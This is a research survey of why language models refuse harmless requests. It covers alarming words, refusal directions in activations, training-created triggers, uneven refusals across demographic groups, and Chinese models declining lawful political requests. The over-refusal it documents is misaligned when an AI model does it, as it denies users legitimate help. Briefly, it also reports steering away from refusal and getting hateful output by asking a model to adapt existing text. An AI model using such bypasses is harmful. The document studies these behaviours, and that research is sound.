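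In models that write out their reasoning before answering, refusal may not depend on the activations alone. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that steering a model away from refusal worked less well when the researchers kept its original written reasoning than when they let the model rewrite it. To measure the effect of the text separately, they gave the model reasoning produced under steering but didn't steer it any further. They concluded that the activations and the written reasoning both contribute to refusal.

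Developers can also train a model to keep categories of refusal separate. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) describes models trained to produce a special token that marks the category of a refusal. The researchers could adjust each category separately by blocking its token. How far categories have their own controls may therefore depend on how developers train the model to refuse.

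## Alarming words and the refusal of harmless requests

A programmer who asks how to kill a Python process wants to stop a running program. A model that declines because killing is wrong is over-refusing. Replacing "a Python process" with "a person" makes the question harmful.

This pair comes from *XSTest*, a test set by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023). They wrote 250 harmless questions that use similar words to harmful ones, 25 for each of ten types, including words with two meanings, figures of speech, violence in games and sport, and historical events. They then edited these questions as little as possible to create 200 harmful counterparts.

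With its original system prompt, Llama 2 70B fully refused 38% of the harmless questions. It partly refused another 21.6%, for example by declining to help with killing and then suggesting ways to kill time at an airport. Without the system prompt, it fully refused 14%. GPT-4 did much better, fully refusing 6.4% of the harmless questions and 97.5% of the harmful ones. These are 2023 models, so the rates are mainly of historical interest.

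Röttger and colleagues attribute the over-refusals to lexical overfitting, meaning the models had learned to react to certain words and phrases regardless of their meaning in context. They suggest that words like "killing" appeared mostly in harmful requests during safety training, but they couldn't check this because the training data were not public.

Alarming words explain some refusals better than others. GPT-4 mostly over-refused questions about private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number, fully refusing 52% of them. The Bond question contains no word as alarming as "kill", but it closely resembles a privacy violation, so a harm category could have triggered the refusal. Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 questions set in a safe context such as a video game, even though it mostly recognized the context, so it was not simply mistaking the game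 for real life.

### Adding or replacing one word

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, edited requests one word at a time to measure how much a single word contributes to refusal. They tested eight open chat models from the Qwen 3.5, Llama 3.2, Gemma 4 and Phi-4 families, with at most 27 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt at least ten times, and another language model judged whether each answer contained an explicit refusal. A prompt could therefore have a refusal rate of, say, 40%, which small changes in wording could raise or lower.

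In the first experiment, the researchers inserted an unrelated alarming word into harmful requests. They used 99 such words and 321 requests that Qwen3.5 4B refused at most 80% of the time (39% on average). The refusal rate rose by 32 percentage points when the word was at the start of the request, 18 points when it was in the middle and 30 points when it was at the end.

The researchers asked the model, in a fresh chat, to name the word that someone had inserted by accident. Refusal rose by about the same amounts on the requests where it almost always named the right word, so the increases don't seem to come from the model failing to notice that the word was out of place.

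All eight models had answered 130 of these requests at least some of the time. Adding a word to the end of those requests raised refusal rates by 10 to 49 points. The increase was smallest in the smallest Qwen model and largest in the largest Qwen model, so greater size did not reduce the effect.

The second experiment replaced a word that was already in the request. The researchers selected harmless requests that the models refused, using OR-Bench, a large test set for over-refusal. In each request, they deleted words and measured the change in the model's activations to find the word that contributed most to refusal. They then replaced that word with a synonym that had no association with harm. Refusal fell by 3 to 28 points, depending on the model, while replacing an unimportant word changed it by at most 2 points.

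A synonym can change a request's meaning, however. Zhang and colleagues had two other language models compare the original and edited requests. One classified 61% of the replacements as preserving the request, and the other classified 79% that way. For the replacements that both accepted, the refusal rate fell by only 2 to 16 points, so part of the original effect probably came from changes in meaning.

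In 57 harmless requests, a phrase such as "without getting caught", rather than a single word, contributed most to refusal. Deleting the phrase lowered refusal by 4 to 50 points. No word in "without getting caught" is alarming by itself, but together the words suggest that the user is doing something wrong. The models evidently responded to hints about intent as well as to single words.

### How different words produce the same shift

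The insertion experiment compared requests with and without an extra word, so some of the effect could have come from adding any word at all. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues combined 96 prompts with 24 pairs of words. Each pair contained an alarming word and a neutral word of similar length, such as "bomb" and "garden". They appended each word to each prompt, recorded the residual stream in a late layer at the decision position, and subtracted:

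D(p, w) = activation with the alarming word − activation with the neutral word

Here p is the prompt and w is the word pair. Everything that the two versions share cancels out, including the original prompt and the oddness of an extra word at the end. The researchers then divided each difference into four parts:

D(p, w) = μ + A(p) + B(w) + I(p, w)

- μ is the average difference over all prompts and word pairs.
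- A(p) is the amount by which the average for one prompt departs from μ.
- B(w) is the amount by which the average for one word pair departs from μ.
- I(p, w) is the remainder, which belongs to one combination of prompt and word pair.

The real differences are vectors, but single numbers are enough to show the method. Suppose two prompts and two word pairs give these differences:

| | Word pair 1 | Word pair 2 |
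|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Prompt 2 | 3 | 1 |

The overall average is μ = 4. Prompt 1 averages 6, so its A is 2, and word pair 1 averages 5.5, so its B is 1.5. The top left entry, 8, equals 4 + 2 + 1.5 + 0.5, where 0.5 is the remainder for that combination.

In Qwen3.5 4B, at the first of the two tokens the researchers measured, μ, the part of the difference common to all the words, accounted for 30% of the total squared length of the differences. That was twice the 15% accounted for by the word pairs, the part that distinguished one word from another. The prompts accounted for 32% and the combinations for 23%. For 21 of the 24 pairs, the average difference had a cosine similarity of at least 0.82 with μ.

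The shared shift, μ, also predicted refusal. The researchers estimated μ from some of the prompts and words and tested it on others. In 95% of the new combinations, the alarming word moved the activation in the same direction. After they removed the average effects of each prompt and word, larger movements still correlated with larger increases in refusal (correlation 0.65).

They then steered all eight models, each with its own μ. Adding 1.5 times μ to prompts without an inserted word raised refusal by 4 to 39 points. Subtracting the same amount from prompts with an inserted word lowered refusal by 9 to 28 points, which undid 41% to 92% of the increase the word had caused. Random directions of the same length changed refusal by at most 2 points. So μ behaves like a refusal direction, although the researchers computed it from pairs of words rather than from harmful and harmless requests.

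At the alarming word itself, 70% to 88% of the difference in activations between the alarming and neutral words was specific to the word, and the difference hardly predicted refusal (a correlation of about 0.2). At that position, the model represents which word it has read. By the decision position, it has turned much of this information into a shift that is similar for "bomb", "illegal" and most of the other words.

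In Qwen3.5 4B, attention from the end of the user's turn was about equal for alarming and neutral words. The information it carried from them differed, and a classifier could tell the two kinds of word apart from that information with at least 92% accuracy. MLPs in the later layers then produced 73% of the shift along μ, while direct attention to the word produced only 1%. Zhang and colleagues examined this mechanism in only one model. It resembles what Lindsey and colleagues described in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where many specific detectors feed a few general features.

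### A ranking of 71,583 words

Because μ gives a common scale, the researchers could use it to compare far more words than they could test through the models' answers. They appended each of 71,583 words to 48 harmless requests that Qwen3.5 4B refused, and calculated

score of a word = average movement along μ / s

where s is the standard deviation of the activations' positions along μ over a large set of harmless requests. Sexual terms, sexual crimes, slurs and words for violent crime had the highest scores. Words that name a tone or literary style had the lowest.

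"Bomb" was only at the 97th percentile, below more than 2,000 other words, partly because the score counts only movement along μ, and "bomb", "rifle" and "grenade" had the shifts least aligned with μ. For example, if two words each move the activation by 5 units, one with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to μ and the other with 0.6, their movements along μ are 4.5 and 3 units. The three weapon words also had the weakest effects on refusal of the 24 words.

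This doesn't explain why the shifts for weapon words are less aligned, and Zhang and colleagues did not test that. One plausible reason is that models learn not to produce explicit sexual terms and slurs, so adding one to a request comes close to asking for that content. By contrast, a question about history, the news or a film can mention a bomb without asking for anything harmful. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for bombs had little effect on refusal until the model combined them with a request to make one.

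A second ranking, made the same way but with 40 ordinary harmless prompts that the model almost always answered, fits this explanation. "Bomb" fell to the 70th percentile and "shoot" from the 91st to the 25th. The ten highest words in the second ranking, mostly sexual terms and slurs, were all above the 99.7th percentile in the first. Weapon words therefore seem to matter mainly when the rest of the request already looks suspicious, while some sexual terms and slurs seem to have a strong effect in almost any request.

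The first ranking predicted refusals well. The researchers appended 40 words from across the ranking to new prompts that Qwen3.5 4B refused about half the time. Words from the bottom 1% lowered refusal by 16.5 points on average, and words from the top 1% raised it by 36.7 points. The correlation between rank and effect was 0.92, and it ranged from 0.54 to 0.96 in the other seven models, each with its own ranking. The rankings differed considerably between models, but 60 words were in the top 1% for all eight.

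The researchers also used their own intuition to pick 24 words that they expected to lower refusal, such as words suggesting an educational or professional purpose. None of the six kinds of word they tried did so.

Appending the ten highest words from the second ranking to 20 other ordinary harmless prompts raised refusal by 37 points compared with neutral words. In 98.6% of the refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request. If a user asks for a short story and then adds the name of a sexual crime, the natural reading is that the story should be about that crime. Because the added word changed the request as the model understood it, the increase is not strong evidence that a word alone can trigger refusal. Replacing a word with a synonym is a fairer test of wording.

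### Sensitive words in over-refused requests

Researchers can also find words that influence refusal by starting from requests that models wrongly refuse. In *EVOREFUSE*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) generated such requests automatically. A language model repeatedly rewrote prompts by adding sensitive words, strong emotions or a misleading context, and combined the most effective versions. A safety check removed harmful rewrites. Of the rest, the search favoured those that Llama 3.1 8B refused most confidently.

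This produced 582 prompts, about 93% of which human annotators judged safe. Llama 3.1 8B refused 65% of them, Claude 3.5 refused 74%, and Mistral 7B refused 12%.

The researchers then calculated how strongly a small change to each token's vector would affect Llama's output. One prompt asked for a recipe for a "dangerous" cake that could "explode" with flavour, and those two words had the most influence. When they were replaced with "bold" and "burst", the model gave a recipe, and the influence shifted to words such as "recipe" and "cake". "Dangerous" and "explode" also stood out on a second measure, which tracks how much information flows from each token. Wu and colleagues concluded that the model relied on sensitive words and neglected the harmless context.

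This can be consistent with the finding that Qwen3.5 4B gives no extra attention to alarming words, because a word's effect also depends on the information that attention carries from it. The two studies also used different models. A more serious limitation is that the search deliberately added sensitive words and kept the prompts that caused refusals. Such words were therefore bound to be prominent in its results, which don't show how often they cause over-refusals in ordinary use.

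In *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* (2025), Pu, Cheng and colleagues generated 450,000 prompts designed to provoke over-refusal in 25 models. Larger models refused fewer of them in the Llama family but more in the Gemma and Qwen families. Words related to theft or insults were influential across several families. Others were more typical of particular families, such as Qwen and Gemma, where they included "sneak" and the ending "ians", which is common in the names of nationalities and religious groups.

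The researchers found these words by training a small classifier to imitate each model's refusals and then analysing the classifier. The classifier may rely on single words more than the model does, so the refusal rates, which come directly from the models, are more reliable.

### How safety training creates triggers

Safety training can also teach a model to associate refusal with phrases that are not alarming. Suppose a training example pairs the request "Can you help me create a fake testimonial video?" with a refusal. Only the fakery is harmful, but the refusal also follows the harmless phrases "Can you help me" and "create a video". Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) call these harmless parts of harmful training requests "refusal triggers" in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*.

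To isolate them, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training request so that it became harmless but kept as much of the original as possible. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving the documents legally. They then trained a version of Llama 3 8B that seldom refused anything, using

training loss = α × loss on harmful requests + (1 − α) × loss on harmless requests

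The loss is lower when the model refuses harmful requests and replies helpfully to harmless ones. The setting α controls the balance between the two.

The model refused 3.6% of the rewritten requests before training and 71.4% after training with α = 0.2. When the researchers paraphrased the rewritten requests in three stages, each less similar to the original, the refusal rate fell to 70.6%, then 64.3%, then 45.4%. The trained model therefore refused most often when requests closely resembled the harmful training examples.

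When they also trained the model with α = 1, which removes all harmless examples from training, it refused every rewritten request and 96.4% of even the least similar paraphrases. A model that has learned only to refuse may refuse almost anything, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of particular phrases.

The remedy was to use the rewritten requests as the harmless training examples and pair them with helpful answers. This teaches the model that the remaining phrases are acceptable and leaves the harmful part as the most useful sign of when to refuse. The researchers compared 248 such examples with about 22,000 from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions:

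| Llama 3 8B | Before safety training | With Alpaca | With matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| General user requests refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| School maths problems refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database tasks refused | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Harmless requests that look harmful refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests not refused | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The matched examples prevented much, but not all, of the over-refusal with about one-ninetieth as much harmless data. The model also refused slightly fewer harmful requests. This drop was larger with reinforcement learning, where the model did not refuse 25.3% of harmful requests with matched examples, compared with 8.2% with Alpaca.

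Over-refusal can have causes other than alarming words. The model trained with Alpaca refused nearly all the school maths problems, even though they contain few such words.

How often a model refuses harmless requests depends on the wording of the refusals it was trained on, as well as on the requests in the training data. *Refuse without Refusal*, which tied refusal to single words such as "drug", also compared training on answers that stated a refusal and then gave a reason with training on answers that gave only the reason. Llama 3.1 8B answered 39% of XSTest's harmless questions after the first kind of training and 71% after the second. It complied with 2% of the requests in one harmful test set after either kind of training. In another harmful test set, it complied with 2% after the first kind and 6% after the second.

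A standard opening seems to contribute to the refusal of harmless requests even when the opening itself doesn't refuse anything. When the researchers put "Thank you for asking!" before every reason, the model answered only 44% of the harmless questions. This may be because a model can learn when to produce a fixed opening from any cue that reliably comes before it, including a single word, but has to work out what is wrong with a request to produce a specific reason. Consistent with this, the share of questions answered rose to 80% when the reasons named the harmful action.

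Training may also stop rewarding improvement too early. In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked a reasoning model during reinforcement learning for safety. Between about steps 40 and 100, its reward was close to the maximum, but over-refusal kept rising. The researchers infer that the model was learning to refuse requests that contained sensitive words. If that earns nearly the full reward, training does little to push the model towards judging intent. Their remedy, which included harmless requests built around the words that most affected refusals, reduced over-refusal by more than 58%.

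### Wording and actual harm

However, Kwon (2026) found in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* that Qwen2.5 1.5B refused all 120 harmful requests in a set without alarming words, as well as all 120 in a set with them.

The results are compatible if wording adds to other evidence of harm. Suppose a model gives a request one score for the harm it would do and another for its wording, and refuses if they total more than 4:

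| Request | Harm | Wording | With the alarming word | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful | 7 | 2 | 9, refuses | 7, refuses |
| Harmless but suspicious | 3 | 2 | 5, refuses | 3, answers |
| Ordinary and harmless | 0 | 2 | 2, answers | 0, answers |

The word contributes the same amount each time, but it changes the outcome only for the request near the boundary between answering and refusing. Most experiments on single words used requests of that kind, either harmful ones that the model often answered or harmless ones that it often refused. Their large effects therefore don't show that most refusals depend on wording. A small contribution from wording can also go undetected when the refusal rate is already 100%, because the rate can't rise.

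Zhang and colleagues also replaced words in plainly harmful requests that the models had refused. In about a quarter of these requests, the word naming the harm had no synonym without a harmful association. Among the rest, replacing words lowered refusal by 8 to 23 points, or by 1 to 10 points when counting only cases where both judges agreed that the request was still the same. The judged harmfulness of the answers rose by at most 4 points. Wording therefore contributes to some refusals of harmful requests, but the models still refused most of the reworded ones. The researchers recommend that safety tests control for vocabulary, because a test full of alarming words can make a model seem better at recognizing harm than it is.

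Over-refusals and refusals of harmful requests also look partly different inside a model. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, studied tasks such as translating a harmful sentence or judging its sentiment, where the text is harmful but the user isn't asking for help in causing harm. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average direction for over-refusals had a cosine similarity of 0.41 with the direction for refusals of harmful requests. Removing the direction for refusals of harmful requests reduced those refusals from 68% to 20%, and reduced over-refusals by less.

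The over-refusal directions also varied from task to task. Some of this difference may come from the prompts, because the harmful ones were mostly direct instructions while the over-refused ones were requests to process a text. Still, a developer who weakens the general refusal direction to reduce over-refusal would remove more of the refusals the model should make.

The direction that Zhang and colleagues derived from single words is sensitive to context. "Kill" was the most influential word in both XSTest's harmless questions and their harmful counterparts. Yet a harmful question was further along the direction than a harmless one in 94% to 99.8% of comparisons, depending on the model. By the decision position, the models had largely distinguished killing a person from killing a process.

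## Requests that name demographic groups

Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, describe a model that refused to list common stereotypes about Mexican people but listed them for French people. The two requests differ only in the group they name. If they are equally harmful, a model that refuses such requests because they are hateful should treat both alike.

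### The same request about 41 groups

To find out how common this is, the researchers collected harmful prompts that could target any group and replaced the target with a blank. They filled the resulting 800 templates with 21 nationalities, ten religions, five genders and five sexual orientations, then gave the 32,800 prompts to three models from 2024: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Attribute | Highest refusal rates | Lowest refusal rates |
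|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Mexican | American, Canadian, French |
| Religion | Jewish, Muslim | Taoist |
| Gender | transgender men and women | men, women |
| Sexual orientation | varied by model | heterosexual |

The differences in refusal rates between groups were statistically significant for every attribute in every model, except for gender in GPT-4o. Mexicans were among the three nationalities with the highest refusal rates in every model, but the other nationalities varied. GPT-4o also had high refusal rates for Chinese and Iranian people, and Llama for Ethiopian and Congolese people.

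Replacing "Jews" with "Jewish people" made no significant difference, so the refusals don't seem to depend on one exact term. The researchers also tested combined groups, such as Mexican transgender men, on half of the templates. When both parts had high refusal rates on their own, the rate for the combination usually fell between them. If each name added to the chance of refusal, the combination should have been refused more often than either part, unless the rates were already too high to rise much.

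Llama also did not always refuse requests that put a protected group's name next to hateful text. It often complied when the researchers asked it to take hateful text about one group and adapt it to another group for which it had refused the direct request. On average, annotators judged 89.5% of 500 such attempts successful, though they disagreed about cases in which the new text was milder.

### Why raw refusal rates mislead

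Many test sets contain different prompts for each group, which makes their refusal rates hard to compare. Suppose a model refuses 50% of toxic prompts and 10% of harmless ones, whichever group they mention. If 80% of the prompts about group A are toxic, but only 20% of those about group B, the raw refusal rates are

A: 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

B: 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10% = 18%

The model treats both groups identically, and the whole difference comes from the choice of prompts. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, corrected for this in an audit of 21 open models. For each group, they calculated the refusal rate it would have with the same mix of toxic and harmless prompts as the whole test set:

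adjusted rate = refusal rate on toxic prompts × toxic share of the test set + refusal rate on harmless prompts × harmless share of the test set

toxicity-adjusted gap = raw rate − adjusted rate

If half of the test set is toxic, the adjusted rate in the example is 30% for both groups, and the gaps are +12 and −12 percentage points. The gap therefore measures how far the mix of prompts distorts a group's raw rate rather than unequal treatment, although the paper also describes positive gaps as overprotection.

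On ToxiGen, a set of about 251,000 prompts concerning 13 groups, the gap in Llama 3 8B reached 1.16 points, for physical disability. The paper also reports 2.16 points for Teuken, a European model, but the largest value in Teuken's breakdown by group is 0.88. With gaps this small, the mix of prompts explains little of the difference between groups.

Comparing only harmless prompts avoids the problem. Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.61% of ToxiGen's harmless prompts overall, but 11.52% of those about Latinos and 16.32% of those about Jewish people. This is weaker evidence than the results from the 800 parallel templates, because the prompts for each group differed in wording and topic.

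Llama 3 8B refused to respond to a harmless prompt in which someone called Judaism their heritage and identity and said they were proud to be Jewish. It cited the risk of discrimination. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that words naming a group can be enough to trigger refusal. This is plausible, but they don't report how the model responded to the same statement about another religion. The prompt also made no request, which may have contributed to the refusal.

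The evidence is weaker for the audit's claim that models protect disabled people less well. Airavata, an Indian model, gave unsafe answers to 8.99% of toxic prompts about mental disability, the highest rate for any group in any model. None of the other 20 models clearly had its highest rate for a disability group. Ratings from the two models used to judge the answers also correlated much less for unsafe answers (0.36) than for over-refusals (0.99).

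### The target of a request and its author

These experiments changed the group that a request was about. A request can also mention the user's own group or the group of a speaker in the request, and the same name may have a different effect in each role.

Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, asked five models for jokes in which a member of one group makes fun of another. They used 80 templates and 33 identities, and compared each pair of groups in both directions:

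asymmetry = |refusal rate when A jokes about B − refusal rate when B jokes about A|

Claude 3.5 Haiku refused jokes by a wealthy person about a poor one 67.5 percentage points more often than the reverse. GPT-4o refused jokes by a White person about a Black one 43.8 points more often than the reverse. Grok 4's gaps were mostly much smaller, although its gap for the same racial pair was 25 points.

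Both versions contain the same two group names, so this is strong evidence against a trigger that depends only on which names appear. The swap also changes the names' positions, but in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the position of an alarming word made a difference of at most 14 points, far less than the largest gaps here. The models must have used information about who was joking about whom.

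Naming the speaker could also make a model more permissive. The models' average refusal rate was about 15 points lower when the joke came from a blind person or a janitor than when the request named only the joke's target.

The speaker in these requests is a character, and the user's identity is unknown. The same is true in *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), which asked 16 open models how a member of a given group would classify a text. The models refused 14.7% of these harmless requests when the viewpoint was that of a Black person, 12.3% for a White person and 4.3% for a man. "White" had the second-highest rate among 15 identities, which would be unexpected if models were only protecting marginalized groups. The racial terms themselves may therefore be triggering refusals. However, asking what a Black or White person would think also invites a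 racial generalization, which a model might have reason to avoid.

In that study, refusal rates depended most on the model, then on the task. When asked to judge how offensive a text was, Llama 2 13B refused 87.4% of requests and Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1%. Newer Qwen models also refused less often than older ones, but Gemma 2 refused more often than Gemma.

To study the user's own identity, Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B to complete about 2,200 sentence openings taken from Wikipedia. Some versions of the request began with a one-line biography. Others had no biography but put the instruction in a dialect. Qwen never refused, so the results come from Gemma:

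| What the request revealed about the user | Responses counted as refusals |
|---|---|
| Black male sales executive | 28.9% |
| White male sales executive | 20.7% |
| Singaporean male sales executive | 18.8% |
| No biography, standard American English | 4.5% |
| No biography, African American Vernacular English | 5.4% |
| No biography, Singaporean English | 0.8% |

Gemma refused 706 of the sentence openings under some of these conditions and completed them under others. Haq and Saldías infer that the user's stated identity was the most likely trigger, because the opening had not changed. But the 706 would also include any opening that Gemma refused with all three biographies and completed without one, which would be an effect of having a biography at all rather than of the identity in it. The best estimate of the effect of identity is the difference between biographies, which was 8.2 percentage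 points between the Black and White users.

Gemma refused outright in only 38 of these 1,743 responses. In the rest, it evaded the task, for example by requesting the full prompt. The White biography produced 15 of the outright refusals and the Black biography seven. The experiment therefore shows that a biography changes how Gemma handles an incomplete sentence, but it is weak evidence that the user's race triggers a safety refusal.

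In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, an early experiment on users' identities, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) compared refusals for fans of different American football teams. GPT-3.5 refused Los Angeles Chargers fans 5 to 10 percentage points more often than Philadelphia Eagles fans, depending on the type of request. It also refused 76% of requests for conservative positions when the user was liberal and 44% when the user was conservative. GPT-3.5 itself wrote the users' biographies, only five for each identity, so they may have reflected its stereotypes more than real users.

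### Risk, training examples or alarming words?

Swapping the group can change how much harm a request would do. One of Khorramrouz and Levy's templates asks for an invented news report that blames a group for global conflicts. A report blaming Taoists would be strange, but one blaming Jews would repeat a conspiracy theory that has long incited violence. A model with a good general test for harm should be more likely to refuse the version about Jews. Khorramrouz and Levy did not measure how the severity of harm changed with the group, so their results are compatible with models using such a test.

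Differences in harm could also explain the results for jokes, since mocking people with less power may do more harm. Kim and colleagues accept that a joke's meaning depends on who tells it to whom, but argue that a fair model should refuse malicious jokes in both directions. But differences in harm don't explain why Llama 3.1 8B refused harmless prompts about Jewish people unusually often, and they don't easily explain why different models protected different nationalities.

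Uneven safety training could explain both. If one developer's training data contained many hateful requests about Ethiopians and another's contained few, their models might protect Ethiopians to different degrees. Al Hasan and Biswas favour an explanation of this kind but could not check it against the training data. A model that learns to refuse hateful requests about Muslims could also come to associate refusal with the word "Muslim", making the word a refusal trigger of the kind Xue and colleagues studied. They found that the harmless requests a model refused were closer to such triggers in its activations than the harmless requests it answered, but this result concerns harmless wording in general rather than group names.

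A group's name would then make refusal more likely by itself. This fits the refusals of harmless prompts and the high rates for both "Black" and "White" viewpoints, but not the large differences between jokes that contain the same two names. A model could still combine a weak reaction to group names with a more detailed assessment of who is attacking whom.

### An experiment inside the model

All these studies of demographic groups measured the models' replies and did not look inside the models. They can show that changing a group changes refusal, but not whether the model represented one version as more harmful. An experiment that could decide between the explanations would have four parts:

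1. Write hateful requests that differ only in the group, and ask people, including members of those groups, to rate the harm each would do. Add harmless requests that name the same groups.
2. Measure each request along a harm direction, which separates harmful from harmless requests whether or not the model refuses them, and along the refusal direction.
3. Give the request about one group the harm component of the request about another, leave the rest of the activation unchanged, and see whether the difference in refusal disappears.
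4. Train copies of the same model on refusals that differ only in how often each group appears.

Researchers have to measure the harm and refusal directions separately. *Minionese* (2026) summarizes work by Zhao and colleagues, who extracted a harm direction at the request and a refusal direction at the tokens after it. They found that a model could still represent a request as harmful when an attack had suppressed its refusal.

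Suppose people rate two requests as equally harmful, but the model refuses only the one about group A. The measurements could then come out in several ways:

| Harm component, A and B | Refusal component, A and B | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 7 and 3 | The group affects refusal without changing the model's representation of harm |
| 8 and 4 | 7 and 3 | The model represents the request about A as more harmful than people do |

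If people had rated the request about A as more harmful, the second row would instead support a real difference in risk. An alarming word could produce either row, but it should also make the model more likely to refuse harmless requests that name group A. The retrained copies would test whether uneven examples can cause the pattern. If they can, the difference between groups should grow or shrink with the number of examples about each.

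Researchers should compute the harm direction from requests that mention no demographic group. In a typical set of harmful prompts, some groups appear mostly as targets of hate, so a direction computed from such a set might partly represent the groups' names. A request about one of those groups would then score as more harmful even if the model had only recognized the name.

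## Requests about China and Chinese politics

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a user asked Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, for help organizing a lawful petition in Canada. The model provided a detailed plan. When the request named Chinese cities instead, it declined and pointed the user towards official channels. This experiment is the clearest test of whether a named entity can trigger refusal, because only the place in the request changes.

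### The same request in three places

The researchers wrote requests about 18 policy topics, such as the minimum wage, election procedures and rules for online speech. Each topic appeared in 12 versions, which combined three factors:

- **Place:** two cities in China, in a foreign democracy or in an invented locale.
- **Activity:** organizing other people (for example, in a petition, strike or boycott) or researching and writing an opinion piece alone.
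- **Position:** support for the government's policy or opposition to it.

The 216 political prompts all concerned lawful and peaceful activities. Within a topic, the prompts for different places differed only in the names of the cities and the government. Another 12 prompts concerned apolitical activities, such as a charity book drive for a library.

The researchers sent the prompts in English to four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) and four American ones (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash). These are the refusal rates for the political prompts:

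| Requests | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| About China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| About a foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| About an invented locale | 28.5% | 0.3% |
| To organize others | 59.7% | 15.0% |
| To write an opinion piece | 32.6% | 0.5% |

The Chinese models' refusal rate rose by 62 percentage points when a request was about China instead of a foreign democracy. The increase was 79 points in DeepSeek, 74 in Kimi, 58 in Qwen and 38 in Doubao. Doubao's increase was the smallest partly because it also refused 61.1% of the requests about foreign democracies, while the other three refused 11% to 13%.

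The results for invented places rule out two other explanations. Naming any city might make a request look more like a real plan, or the models might be unusually willing to help with politics in well-known democracies. Either explanation should have led to different results for invented and foreign places, but the difference was only 4.5 points, and a statistical test confirmed that it was smaller than 10 points. The control is slightly weakened because some of the invented names, including Springfield and Georgetown, belong to real towns.

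Comparing Chinese models with American ones is much less informative. Liu and colleagues also tested whether the Chinese models' extra refusals were concentrated in political requests, using 58 harmful political prompts and 58 equally harmful prompts on other subjects. The estimate was 18.4 points, but randomly reassigning the models' nationalities produced one at least as large 24% of the time. The difference disappeared when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

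### Organizing and expressing an opinion

The other two factors also affected the Chinese models' refusals:

| | Supports the government | Opposes the government |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion piece | 23.6% | 41.7% |
| Organizing others | 53.7% | 65.7% |

Organizing raised refusal by 27.1 points on average, and opposition to the government raised it by 15.0 points. Organizing raised refusal slightly more for requests that supported the government (30.1 points) than for those that opposed it (24.0 points). This interaction of about −6 points is small and statistically uncertain, so the two effects mostly add together.

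The Chinese models refused requests to mobilize people peacefully in support of the government more often than they refused requests for opinion pieces criticizing it. A model that refused only criticism of the government would have helped with the mobilization, so these models seem to respond to an abstract category, political collective action, as well as to a named entity. The requests in this category involved protests, petitions, boycotts, sit-ins, strikes and public meetings, so no single alarming word defines it. Liu and colleagues connect this pattern with earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors tolerated much criticism but removed posts that could help people act together.

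The category of request also affects refusals when the request is not about China. The Chinese models refused 258 organizing requests, but only 144 organizing requests were about China, so they must have refused at least 114, or 40%, of those about other places. By the same arithmetic, they refused at most 13% of requests for opinion pieces about other places. Doubao probably accounts for much of this difference, because it produced 44 of the 69 refusals concerning foreign democracies.

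Organizing in general may explain part of the effect. Among the apolitical prompts, organizing an activity raised refusal by 8 points compared with doing something similar alone. The increase was about 19 points larger for political requests, but this estimate is uncertain because there were only 12 apolitical prompts and four models.

The average also hides large differences between models. Organizing raised refusal by 49 points in Doubao, 42 in Qwen and 19 in Kimi, but lowered it by 2 points in DeepSeek, whose refusals depended almost entirely on the place.

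### Could the risk to the user explain the refusals?

As with demographic groups, changing the country named in a request may also change how much harm the request could cause. Someone who organizes a protest in Beijing is more likely to be arrested than someone who does so in Washington, even if the protest is peaceful. A model with a general test for harm might refuse to help with the Beijing protest to protect the user.

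This could explain much of what the American models did, because their refusals were concentrated where the user would face the most danger. The published rates and effect sizes imply that these models refused about two-thirds of requests to organize against the Chinese government's policies, about a quarter of requests to organize in support of them, and almost no requests for opinion pieces about China.

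That explanation fits the Chinese models poorly. They answered only 40 of the 288 requests about China. Of the 288, 72 asked for an opinion piece supporting the Chinese government, so the models must have refused at least 32 of those 72, or 44%. Praising a government policy in a newspaper puts nobody at risk and involves neither criticism nor collective action. The most likely trigger for these refusals is the Chinese setting, perhaps combined with the political subject.

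### Telling opinion from mobilization

The Chinese models might have refused to write opinion pieces because they misclassified the requests as attempts to organize people. To test this, Liu and colleagues gave the same models the prompts again, this time in Chinese, and asked them to classify each request instead of carrying it out.

DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi completed the whole task. Together, they correctly labelled 95.2% of the requests for opinion pieces as not mobilizing anyone, and 99.8% of the organizing requests as mobilizing. They also classified the apolitical prompts correctly. Yet in their earlier English replies, the models had refused 20.6% of the requests that they themselves labelled as not mobilizing (35.1% for DeepSeek, 17.6% for Qwen and 7.9% for Kimi).

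Doubao sometimes refused even to classify, declining 61 of 72 times when the request was to organize people in China over a political issue and only once otherwise.

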